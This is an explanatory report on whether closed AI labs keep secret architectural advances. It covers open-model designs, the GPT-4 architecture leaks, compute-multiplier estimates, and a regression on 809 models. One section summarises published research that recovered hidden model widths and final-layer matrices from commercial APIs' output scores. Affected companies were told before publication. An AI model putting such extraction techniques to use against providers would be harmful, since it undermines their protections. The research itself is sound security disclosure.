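MiniMax did not claim that these negative results ruled out efficient attention, and it expected such methods to become more useful as inputs grew. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), a blog post by a researcher who works on hybrid models, reports that many people online nevertheless concluded within days that efficient attention was dead. By June 2026 MiniMax had adopted another efficient method, a sparse attention for its M3 model, according to the references in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026).

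Alibaba moved in the opposite direction in 2025. Its Qwen3 models, released that spring, use full attention in every layer. Qwen3-Next, released in September, uses a linear method called Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. For each new token, Gated DeltaNet looks up the value already stored under the token's key, compares it with the new value and writes only the difference. It also lets old information fade. *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) traces Gated DeltaNet to two public designs, Mamba-2 and DeltaNet. Researchers had already published the combination in December 2024.

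In October 2025, Moonshot AI published Kimi Delta Attention, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet fades a head's whole memory at one rate, while Kimi Delta Attention uses a separate rate for each row of the memory matrix, so the model can keep some kinds of information longer than others. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that if all the rates are equal, this reduces to Gated DeltaNet's forgetting rule. Kimi Team's *Kimi Linear* describes its model as the first linear-attention hybrid to outperform full attention in fair comparisons. That same month, MiniMax reported the opposite experience with an older type of linear attention.

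Another developer has since tested the refinement. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, a technical report from November 2026, compares the two methods in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. In these tests, switching to Kimi Delta Attention, a small change to a public idea, reduced loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

Moonshot's larger models show how quickly such ideas can spread. Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has 384 experts and a design much like DeepSeek-V3's. It was trained with a modified version of Muon, an optimizer that had emerged from the nanoGPT speedrun less than a year earlier. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3, released a year after K2, as essentially Kimi Linear scaled up from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 also adds a way of compressing experts that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra uses too, and "attention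 residuals", which let a layer draw selectively on earlier layers. These raise training costs by about 4% and improve results slightly but consistently.

In November 2026, Moonshot replaced K3's full-attention layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention to make K3.1 Pro. Raschka also lists GLM-5.3-Flash, from another developer, as combining Moonshot's linear attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention and constrained residual connections. Competitors have therefore adopted at least some of the new open designs.

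Moonshot is also one of the few developers to estimate the combined gain. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026), the company puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of K2 a year earlier. Byrnes estimated that architecture and other changes to the core algorithm contributed about 30% a year. The two figures don't directly conflict, because Moonshot's also includes better data and training methods, which the company did not separate out. But if even half of the 2.5-fold gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from architecture, that would be a gain of about 60% in one year.

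### New and already public features

For closed labs' models, the disclosure column in this table gives the date the lab revealed it used a feature. A feature counts as new if the developer that used it was also the first to publish it.

| Feature | First public paper | First known use in a large model | Disclosure | New or already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labs with closed flagships** | | | | |
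| Routing among experts | 2017 | Google's GShard, 2020 | Gemini 1.5, February 2024; Grok-1, March 2024; Llama 4, April 2025; gpt-oss, August 2025 | Already public |
| Alternating windowed and full attention | 2019 | GPT-3, 2020 | Gemma 2, 2024; gpt-oss, August 2025 | Already public |
| Learned bias in the softmax | 2023, in similar forms | gpt-oss, 2025 | August 2025 | Small variation |
| Position signal in only some layers | 2022, for models with none | Cohere's Command R7B, 2024 | Llama 4, April 2025 | Already public |
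| Keys reused as values | 2026 | Gemma 4, 2026 | 2026 | Public for months at most |
| Images without an encoder | 2023 | Adept's Fuyu-8B, 2023 | Gemma 4, 2026 | Already public |
| **Labs that publish in detail** | | | | |
| Many small experts | January 2024 | DeepSeekMoE, 2024 | January 2024 | New |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, 2024 | May 2024 | New |
| Predicting several tokens | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | December 2024 | Already public |
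| Lightning Attention | 2024 | MiniMax-01, 2025 | January 2025 | Already public, new at this size |
| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Qwen3-Next, 2025 | September 2025 | Already public |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | 2025 | New |
| Kimi Delta Attention | October 2025 | Kimi Linear, 2025 | October 2025 | New refinement |
| Constrained residual mixing | December 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | December 2025 | New refinement |
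| Attention residuals | 2026 | Kimi K3, 2026 | 2026 | New |
| Upper layers fed by the lower half | 2024, in a simpler form | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 | September 2026 | New variation |

The pattern in the table is more likely to come from closed labs choosing carefully what to release than from open developers inventing and closed labs copying. The second explanation would be surprising, given how much more money and computing power the closed labs have.

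### What a lab can leave out of a release

OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-5 or o3. It built gpt-oss for release and could have replaced any component it wanted to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab has a major secret architecture, and an 80% chance that a lab with such a secret would keep it out of a public model. If a release contains nothing new, the probability of a secret falls only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.5), or 44%. If the chance of keeping it out were 20% instead, the probability would fall to 17%.

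The releases therefore differ in value as evidence. Grok-1 and Llama 4 are the best evidence in one respect, because each was its developer's leading model. But xAI was still catching up in 2023, and Llama 4 is not evidence about Meta's later work. Gemma models are small, so they would not include a method that helps only in very large models.

Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Meta's closed Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Three of every four layers use windowed attention with rotary encoding, and the fourth uses full attention with no position signal. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* finds the design similar to Gemma's. Meta offers the stronger Muse Spark only as a service, and WaveSpeed reports that Meta's technical blog says Spark was built on a new architecture. A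 distilled model need not share its teacher's structure, so inspecting Glimmer reveals almost nothing about Spark's architecture.

To leave a good component out of gpt-oss, however, OpenAI would have had to design and test a second architecture, and the larger model's training run alone took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. A company that wants its open model to perform well has some reason to reuse a design that its staff already know. OpenAI has used alternating windows since GPT-3, so they look more like its usual practice than an attempt to hide its current designs. The release therefore deserves some weight, especially as evidence about older or smaller OpenAI models.

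Parameters also show only the parts of a model that run when someone uses it. A lab can delete components that help only during training, and the parameter file does not record the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the training text. OpenAI described gpt-oss's data as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its data. The scores of gpt-oss could therefore depend heavily on private data or on training methods from OpenAI's closed models, and a reader of the model card couldn't tell how much.

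Occasionally a release reveals more than its developer intended. MiniMax accidentally left code for windowed attention in M2's files, and the company described its failed experiment partly because users asked about the code.

### Whether closed labs had the same ideas first

A closed lab may have had an idea before anyone published it, as GCHQ did. Google offered Gemini 1.5 with inputs of up to a million tokens in early 2024. MiniMax matched that length in January 2025 and DeepSeek in 2026, and both explained how. Google may have had its own form of compressed or sparse attention two years before DeepSeek-V4, or it may have used fairly ordinary attention and spread the computation over many more chips. Google's report mentions architectural changes, which makes the first explanation more likely but does not confirm it.

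The same uncertainty applies to residual connections. Google credited better signal propagation for part of Gemini 2.5's improvement. About half a year later, DeepSeek published its constraint on residual mixing, which also addresses signal propagation. The two companies may have found similar solutions or quite different ones. The open developers may also have discovered methods that the closed labs had missed, since limited access to advanced chips gave the open developers a strong reason to save memory and computation.

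Closed labs can also adopt open developers' published designs without disclosing it. They therefore have access to at least the architectural knowledge that has been published, and that knowledge grew considerably between DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K3.

Several companies kept finding new architectural ideas while the largest labs said little, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that few such ideas exist. This record is more consistent with the claim that few ideas greatly reduce the compute needed for training. Raschka observes that nearly all the new components in K3, except attention residuals, make the model cheaper to run. These savings matter commercially because long inputs and lengthy reasoning are now much of what models handle, but an estimate of training efficiency would include few of them.

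## What have leaks, staff statements and outside measurement shown?

Leaks, staff remarks and measurements of a model's behaviour give outsiders some evidence about designs that labs keep secret. Most of this evidence concerns size and cost, and only a little concerns the structure of the layers. For example, within four months of GPT-4's launch in March 2023, people outside OpenAI had described it as a mixture-of-experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters, roughly ten times as many as GPT-3.

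### Who described GPT-4

George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving startup comma.ai, gave the first specific public account of GPT-4's architecture. In an interview published by the podcast Latent Space on June 20, 2023, he said GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part, or 1.76 trillion in total. Soumith Chintala of Meta, a co-founder of the PyTorch software project, wrote on Twitter that he "might have heard the same" and that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it out loud. A day earlier, Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's work on Bing, had hinted at something similar. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed* found the story very plausible but called it a rumour, because Hotz and Chintala did not work at OpenAI and Parakhin never explicitly confirmed it.

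On July 10, Patel and Wong published a longer account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), based on what they called many sources. They wrote it for SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. Most of the details were behind a paywall, but they soon appeared on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each and a router that picks two experts for each token. OpenAI reportedly trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens for around $63 million.

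Both accounts give a total of just under 1,800 billion parameters (8 × 220 and 16 × 111), but they disagree on the number of experts. Two experts of 111 billion parameters make 222 billion, so Hotz may have mistaken the number of parameters active per token for the size of one expert. He also said OpenAI ran "16 inferences" for each output, which could be a garbled version of the 16 experts.

The leaked figures also imply that training took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, 55 times as many as GPT-3 required. This counts six operations per active parameter per token, for 222 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens. The attention layers would add some more. If all 1.8 trillion parameters had been used for every token, the total would have been about eight times as high.

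In March 2024 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, gave the same total in a keynote speech. In Chiang's transcript, *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he says that OpenAI's latest state-of-the-art model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) identifies the model as GPT-4. Using rough arithmetic on stage, Huang estimated that training it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is less than twice the figure that the leak implies.

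Huang's remark supports the reported size more than the reported design, because he did not call the model a mixture-of-experts. NVIDIA came closer to doing so in a technical post about its GB200 system, where it used a model called GPT-MoE-1.8T as an example. Tirumala and Wong (2024) also put that model on a chart beside GPT-3 and Llama 3.1 at Hot Chips, a chip design conference. NVIDIA did not name the developer in either place. OpenAI trains its models on NVIDIA's chips, so NVIDIA probably knew the true figure. But the leaked figure had been public for eight months by the time of the keynote, and NVIDIA could have reused it.

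| Source | Access to the facts | Claim | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz, June 2023 | None known | Eight parts of 220 billion parameters | Low for details; later accounts support the total |
| Chintala, June 2023 | None known | Had perhaps heard the same | Low, since both men may have heard one rumour |
| Parakhin, June 2023 | Senior post at OpenAI's main partner | A hint | Good access, but too vague to add much |
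| Patel and Wong, July 2023 | Unnamed sources | 16 experts, two per token, 1.8 trillion parameters | Moderate to good; the figures fit together |
| Huang, March 2024 | OpenAI's chip supplier | About 1.8 trillion parameters | Good, though possibly not independent |

OpenAI made no statement when the story broke and has not published GPT-4's architecture since. Together, the accounts make it very likely that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model and likely that it had close to 1.8 trillion parameters. The number of experts is less certain because it comes from a single set of leaked details.

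### The disclosure lag

The idea was public long before GPT-4. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) described the method, with up to several thousand experts in a layer. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus and Zoph (2021) simplified the routing and trained models with up to a trillion parameters. They released their code and trained parameters, and their smaller models trained up to seven times as fast as comparable ordinary models with the same computing resources. In December 2021, Du, Huang and colleagues described a model with 1.2 trillion parameters in *GLaM*. It outperformed GPT-3 overall on 29 language tasks, took a third of the energy to train and needed half the operations to run. GPT-4 finished training eight months later, in August 2022.

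Outsiders had no strong open model of the same kind until five and a half months after the leak. Willison (2023) recorded that Mistral posted a download link to Mixtral 8x7B without explanation on December 8, 2023, and published a description three days later. Each layer has eight experts and uses two for each token. According to *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), the model outperforms GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, finds no new routing method in Mixtral and attributes its importance to taking a conventional design from training to practical use in a model anyone could download.

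| Event | Date | Months from the end of GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* | January 2017 | 67 before |
| *Switch Transformers* | January 2021 | 19 before |
| *GLaM* | December 2021 | 8 before |
| GPT-4 finishes training | August 2022 | 0 |
| OpenAI launches GPT-4 and withholds its architecture | March 2023 | 7 after |
| Hotz's interview | June 2023 | 10 after |
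| Report by Patel and Wong | July 2023 | 11 after |
| Mistral releases Mixtral | December 2023 | 16 after |
| Huang's keynote | March 2024 | 19 after |

The disclosure lag was ten months, counting from the end of training to Hotz's interview. The true lag was somewhat longer, because OpenAI must have settled on the design before training began. For some people it was much shorter. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, published on January 24, 2023, seven weeks before GPT-4's launch, promised paying subscribers an account of specific techniques that OpenAI would use in the model. Patel and Wong later wrote that the article had revealed the architecture at a high level. Staff at rival labs may also have known early, if Chintala was right that such information circulated privately. If only the developer's own confirmation counts as disclosure, the lag has lasted more than four years and continues.

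OpenAI therefore hid that it had adopted the idea and that the idea worked in a leading commercial model. That was useful information in early 2023. Patel and Wong name GPT-3, PaLM, Llama, Falcon and MPT as models that still used the dense design, in which every parameter processes every token. An outsider looking at these models could reasonably have concluded that mixture-of-experts was an interesting research method with little practical value. Mixture-of-experts would have appeared on a list of published ideas at that time, but not on a list of those in use at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues had already counted mixture-of-experts, so the leak does not change their total.

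Hotz told Latent Space that "mixture models are what you do when you're out of ideas", and that companies keep secrets when what they have is not very impressive. Patel and Wong were more respectful of OpenAI's engineering, but they also argued that the company kept GPT-4's architecture closed because others could replicate it. In Semafor's *It's not magic*, an interviewee from SemiAnalysis recalls that GPT-4 first seemed like magic but looked "quite logical" once the firm had analyzed it.

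GPT-4 is a good example of a secret design that wasn't new, but other secret designs may be. Leaks tend to contain facts that are easy to repeat, such as the number of parameters. A better way to set a model's initial values, or an unusual form of attention, is harder to explain and would interest fewer people. Patel and Wong promised their subscribers "unique implemented techniques", but The Decoder's summary of the leaked details contains no architectural idea that was new at the time.

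### What people at the labs and their suppliers have said

No leak about a later flagship model seems to have been as detailed as the one about GPT-4. More recent evidence is mainly general remarks. NVIDIA writes in *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* that "virtually any frontier model" now has a mixture-of-experts architecture. NVIDIA supplies many of the developers and is in a position to know. However, the models it names are open ones, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and the post advertises hardware that suits this design.

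In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Amodei explains how companies improve their models and refers in passing to the basic transformer architecture "that all of today's models use". He runs Anthropic, so he knows what architecture Claude uses, and he had no obvious reason to mislead readers about it because he was not arguing about architecture. The remark is good evidence that Anthropic had not replaced the transformer by early 2025, though a model can differ from GPT-2 in many ways and still be a transformer.

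Amodei also praised the design of DeepSeek-V3, calling its handling of the key-value cache and the way it pushed mixture-of-experts further than before particularly innovative. If Anthropic had been using the same methods for years, he would have had less reason to call them innovative. The praise is also more credible because it was in tension with his main argument, that DeepSeek had achieved nothing out of the ordinary. But he left open how much of this the American labs already had, writing that they would soon apply DeepSeek's innovations "to the extent" that they had not already discovered them.

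### Amodei's compute multipliers

In the same essay, Amodei gives compute multipliers of about 1.2, 2 and occasionally 10, and guesses that the overall gain is about 4-fold a year. A company could reach that rate with two 2-fold discoveries a year, seven or eight 1.2-fold ones, or one 10-fold discovery every 20 months.

Amodei reached the figure of 4 by adjusting an older estimate. A 2020 paper from his team at OpenAI put algorithmic progress at about 1.68-fold a year. He thought the pace had probably increased since then, and noted that the old figure left out efficiency and hardware. His essay also lists new generations of hardware among the things that shift the cost curve, so the 4-fold rate appears to cover more than algorithms. Two months later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said the cost of a given level of intelligence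 falls by about 4-fold a year because companies are getting better at producing the same results "algorithmically". A forecaster who had only the second statement would attribute the whole factor to software progress.

The figure also matters to the essay's political argument. Amodei wanted the United States to keep strict controls on chip exports to China, and many people saw DeepSeek's low costs as a sign that the controls had failed. He replied that V3 was on trend, because a year of normal progress should make a model 3 to 4 times cheaper to train and V3 was worse than the leading American models by a factor of about 2. A training cost 8 times lower would therefore have been unremarkable. DeepSeek had reported about $6 million, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's".

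Amodei's reasoning depends on costs falling quickly. Suppose Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, five times as much as V3. If costs fall 4-fold a year, DeepSeek did slightly worse than expected. At the older rate of 1.68, the expected saving would have been only 3.4-fold, and DeepSeek would have comfortably beaten the trend. Amodei may well be right about the rate, and he has seen data that outsiders have not. But a high figure helped his case for export controls, which would also hold back a competitor of Anthropic's.

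### Byrnes's criticism

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that the 4-fold rate includes gains that an outsider would not classify as algorithmic. Some may come from better data, such as text that experts write for a lab, and others from adapting software to new hardware. For example, Anthropic might buy chips that can work with less precise numbers, then change its training method so that the lower precision hardly harms the model. If costs fall by a factor of 1.3, its staff may count this as an algorithmic gain. A forecaster who also counts the new chips as better hardware would then count the same gain twice.

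A third group consists of optimizations, such as faster code for a particular chip. Byrnes thinks these could make a hastily written training program 20 times faster, and could still make a program 3 times faster after it has had many months of work. FlashAttention, which computes ordinary attention with fewer slow memory transfers, made some training runs three times as fast. But a company cannot use more than 100% of a chip's capacity or store a number in less than one bit, so the gains from optimization on fixed hardware must run out. Byrnes does not believe optimization could provide a 4-fold gain every year.

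Some readers told Byrnes that Amodei might have meant only the current rate. Byrnes thought this too generous and insisted that Amodei must mean at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years. The essay partly supports the readers, since Amodei refers to "the number today" and says progress has sped up. If the yearly gain had risen steadily from 1.68 to 4 over those seven years, the total would be about 800-fold. Byrnes allows a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware over the same period and a factor of 10 for changes to the core learning algorithm. Dividing 800 by both leaves a factor of about 13 for data, optimization and methods for long inputs. In his account of nanochat, Byrnes gave data and optimization a combined factor of 20.

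On these assumptions, Byrnes and Amodei hardly disagree about the facts. Even a 3,000-fold total would leave a factor of 50, which is high but not absurd. Byrnes's objection is strong against forecasters who treat the 4-fold rate as a measure of architecture or multiply it by a separate estimate of hardware progress. It is weaker against Amodei's essay, which mentions hardware. The 10-fold multipliers are the most interesting for the stagnation argument, but Amodei did not indicate whether they were changes to the network, the data or something else.

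### Secrets worth $100 million

Amodei also put a dollar value on unpublished methods at the March 2025 event. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* quotes him, via TechCrunch, as saying "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that he assumed foreign agencies were targeting his company, and that some had already obtained sensitive information from American developers. He was asking for the government's help at the time, which gave him a reason to stress how valuable the secrets were.

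Even a small discovery could justify the price. On a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion, a method that saves $100 million is a compute multiplier of only 1.11. On a $10 billion run, it would be 1.01. The value of such a method comes mostly from the size of the run, so secrets can become more valuable every year as runs get larger, even if the ideas behind them don't improve.

A few lines of code can move a normalization step, change a learning-rate schedule, set a rule for filtering data, or add a learned bias to the softmax, as OpenAI did in gpt-oss. Many published improvements to the transformer are just as short. A secret this short is also easy to remember and take to another company.

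### What output scores reveal

In 2024 two groups of researchers showed that outsiders could directly measure the width of some closed models. The width, d, is the number of entries in a language model's final vector. At its last step, the model multiplies this vector by a matrix to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary often has 50,000 tokens or more, while d is usually a few thousand, so the scores can't vary independently. If a model had a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, every possible list of scores would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. A real model's scores lie in a d-dimensional part of a much larger space, so outsiders can work out d from sufficiently detailed scores.

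*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this principle on models that OpenAI was selling at the time. It found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which match two of the smaller models in the GPT-3 paper, and recovered each model's entire final matrix for less than $20. It also determined the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, but withheld it at OpenAI's request. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated that width at about 4,096, a third of GPT-3's.

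This is much firmer evidence than a rumour, because it follows from the mathematics of the last layer and other researchers could check it, but it establishes only the model's width. An ordinary transformer has about 12d² parameters per layer, where d is the width, so one with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers has about 6.4 billion parameters, plus its token tables. Finlayson and his co-authors therefore thought that GPT-3.5 Turbo might have about 7 billion, unless it was a mixture-of-experts. Researchers cannot tell which from the width, since Mistral's first model, with 7 billion parameters, and Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts with 47 billion, both have a width of 4,096 and 32 layers. They also cannot infer the form of attention or the position signal from the width.

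Both groups told the affected companies before publishing the method, which revealed one number about each model. In response, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive, partly by limiting the detail in the scores customers could obtain.

### What speed suggests

Speed gives a rougher indication of a model's size. To generate a token, the chips must read every parameter it uses from memory, and the speed of that reading limits how fast text appears. Patel and Wong used this to argue that GPT-4 was sparse, meaning it used only some of its parameters for each token. They estimated that a service must generate at least 8 tokens a second to keep up with an average reader, and about 33 for the fastest readers.

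GPT-4's speed offers a rough check on the leaked details. According to The Decoder, OpenAI ran GPT-4 on clusters of 128 chips, with each layer split among eight chips and the layers spread over 16 such groups. A token passes through the groups one after another, so only eight chips work on it at a time. Eight NVIDIA A100 chips can together read about 16 trillion bytes a second. If each parameter takes two bytes, the two active experts' 222 billion parameters take 0.44 trillion bytes, which allows up to 36 tokens a second. A dense model would have to read all 1.8 trillion parameters for each token, which would allow only 4.4 tokens a second, slower than an average person reads. GPT-4 was faster than that, so the leaked size is hard to reconcile with a dense model on this hardware.

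But the speed cannot confirm the leaked size. Only active parameters enter the calculation, so a dense model with 222 billion parameters would run just as fast. Patel and Wong could infer from the speed that most of GPT-4's parameters were inactive only because they knew from their sources that it had more than a trillion.

The calculation also assumes that the chips serve one user at a time. A busy server processes many users' tokens together, and the model routes different tokens to different experts. With 16 experts and two per token, a batch of 16 randomly routed tokens would use about 88% of the experts in each layer. The chips must then read most of the model, and each user may wait almost as long as with a dense model of the same total size. The operator still benefits, because each token needs fewer operations and each memory read serves many users. An analyst who assumed one user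 at a time would therefore overestimate the number of active parameters.

Other techniques cause errors in the opposite direction, because they can make a large model fast enough to be mistaken for a smaller one. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two doubles the maximum speed. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, so the large model can produce more than one token each time the chips read its parameters.

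### What price suggests

Price is harder to interpret than speed because it reflects the company's profit margin as well as everything that affects speed. Even the true cost would mislead an analyst who assumed that it rose in proportion to active parameters. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 cost about three times as much to run as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which on that assumption would mean about 525 billion active parameters. The leaked figure, excluding the attention layers, is less than half of that. According to the leak, the difference arose because GPT-4 needed larger clusters and used less of their capacity.

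New hardware can greatly reduce the cost of running an unchanged model. NVIDIA projected that its GB200 system would run GPT-MoE-1.8T up to 30 times as fast per chip as the previous generation, at 20 tokens a second per user. This is a seller's projection for a favourable case, and part of the gain comes from using lower-precision numbers. Still, an outsider who saw a large price cut after such an upgrade could easily attribute it to a new architecture.

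Outsiders rarely know how much of a price cut comes from changes to the model itself. In a hypothetical 12-fold cut, new chips might account for a factor of 3, less precise numbers for 2 and a smaller profit margin for 1.5, which leaves a factor of only 1.33 for the model. A company can also find a better architecture, keep its price steady and take the saving as profit.

Distillation can also lower the price of reaching an old score with no change in design. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price, and that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model to train it. If that is true, distillation from a larger model can't explain the fall in price, which works out to about 6-fold a year. Newer chips, better data, a smaller model or a different profit margin still could.

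Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. This 750-fold drop is far faster than the average, so the rate depends heavily on the chosen test and score.

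An earlier study by Gundlach and others, which Byrnes cites, tried to isolate the part of the price decline that comes from better algorithms. They used only open models, which many companies can host, so competition should keep prices close to costs. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, they estimated that better algorithms lowered prices about 3-fold a year. The study's periods and tests differ from Epoch AI's, so margins and hardware may not account for the whole gap between this rate and Epoch AI's 13-fold rate. Byrnes attributes most of the 3-fold rate to distillation. If he is right, prices could keep falling this quickly for years without any change in architecture.

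## Do closed labs get more from their compute than public methods explain?

Prices depend on chips and profit margins as well as on models, so some researchers instead compare a model's test scores with the compute used to train it. If a closed lab has better methods than those publicly known, its models should score higher than other developers' models trained with the same compute. Outsiders can look for this gap without knowing the methods. However, private data, distillation or a wrong estimate of the compute could produce the same gap.

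### Gopher and the open models of 2023

In one such case, according to a reader of Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher got ten times as much from its compute as the open Pythia and Cerebras-GPT models of 2023. The reader said that none of the three developers had used distillation or chosen text to resemble the test. Gopher was also at a disadvantage, because DeepMind trained it before the Chinchilla rule, which Cerebras-GPT followed.

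Byrnes asked whether DeepMind's secret methods could be worth more than two years of public knowledge, or whether the open developers had made beginners' mistakes. The reader mostly declined to comment, but thought the open developers hadn't made a simple mistake and were just behind where DeepMind had been in 2021.

Byrnes leaned towards data as the explanation. DeepMind's private collection, MassiveText, has 2.1 terabytes of books and 2.7 terabytes of news. The Pile, which both open families used, has only about 0.1 terabytes of books. Byrnes also argued that Gopher's age supports this explanation, since an older model would normally have worse algorithms. That argument is weak because a lab with good secret methods could easily be two years ahead of the public.

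The difference in the share of books is also smaller than the difference in collection size. DeepMind had about 20 times as much book text to choose from, but the share of books in Gopher's training text was only roughly twice as high. Books supplied 27% of the text that DeepMind sampled for Gopher, while the Pile's main book collection makes up about an eighth of the Pile. Researchers could settle the question by training a public recipe on MassiveText, but DeepMind has not released it.

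### A regression on 809 models

Matthias Mertens and two colleagues at MIT looked for the same kind of surplus in 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, they measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects, and adjusted the scores for random guessing. They calculated training compute, c, as six operations per parameter per token. Then they fitted this formula:

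ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ c + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the adjusted score as a fraction, and the left side is its log-odds, which can rise without limit while the score stays below 100%. The term δ depends on the release period and represents progress that all developers share. The term ν depends on the developer, and Mertens and colleagues call it the "secret sauce". The term ε is what remains for an individual model.

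They estimated β at 0.789, so ten times as much compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by β and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The shared effect for the last period is 0.692, which gives 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. A typical developer in late 2024 could therefore match a model from early 2023 with 7.5 times less compute.

The table shows the effects for the ten main developers, measured against a group of small developers.

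| Developer | Effect on log-odds | Standard error | Equivalent compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

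Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in performance and company effects for 14%, while 47% remains unexplained. At the frontier, compute matters much more. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to it. They compared Llama 2 70B, the top model of the first period with a score of 30.2%, with GPT-4.5, the top model of the last period with 84.6%. The gain is 2.5 in log-odds, which they divide as follows:

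| Source of the gain | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI's and Meta's effects | +0.3 |
| Effects specific to the two models | −1.3 |

The last figure is negative because GPT-4.5 scored lower than the formula predicts for an OpenAI model with that much compute, while Llama 2 70B scored higher than it predicts for a Meta model. Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. In a similar analysis of a mathematics test, compute accounted for about 73% of frontier performance. If these figures are right, secret methods have contributed little to frontier performance.

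### What the company effects contain

The two largest company effects belong to Nvidia and Microsoft, which have explained much of how they train their small models. Mertens and colleagues use Nvidia's Minitron 4B to illustrate how little compute such models now need. It slightly outscores an older Google model while using 50 times less compute. Nvidia made Minitron by removing parts of a larger model and then distilling the larger model into what was left, but the compute figure covers only the small model's own training. Microsoft's Phi models were trained partly on text that larger models had written, and the compute used to generate that text isn't counted either. The 61-fold advantage therefore largely reflects distillation and carefully prepared data, and much of the method is public.

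The company effect could also understate the gain from a secret architecture, because the formula gives each company one fixed effect for the whole period. If OpenAI had adopted a better design in 2024, only its later models would have benefited, and part of the gain would appear in ε. That term is large enough that, even after adjusting for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets as much from its compute as a model at the 10th percentile would get from 41 times as much compute. The difference could come from new methods, but also from fine-tuning, specialization or luck.

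The estimated effect of shared progress is 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last, so the regression shows no shared progress after about early 2024. This does not establish stagnation, because the standard errors, 0.18 and 0.13, are large enough to allow for a substantial gain. The result also depends partly on which versions people chose to upload, since many of the 809 models are modified versions of the same base models.

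### How uncertain the result for OpenAI is

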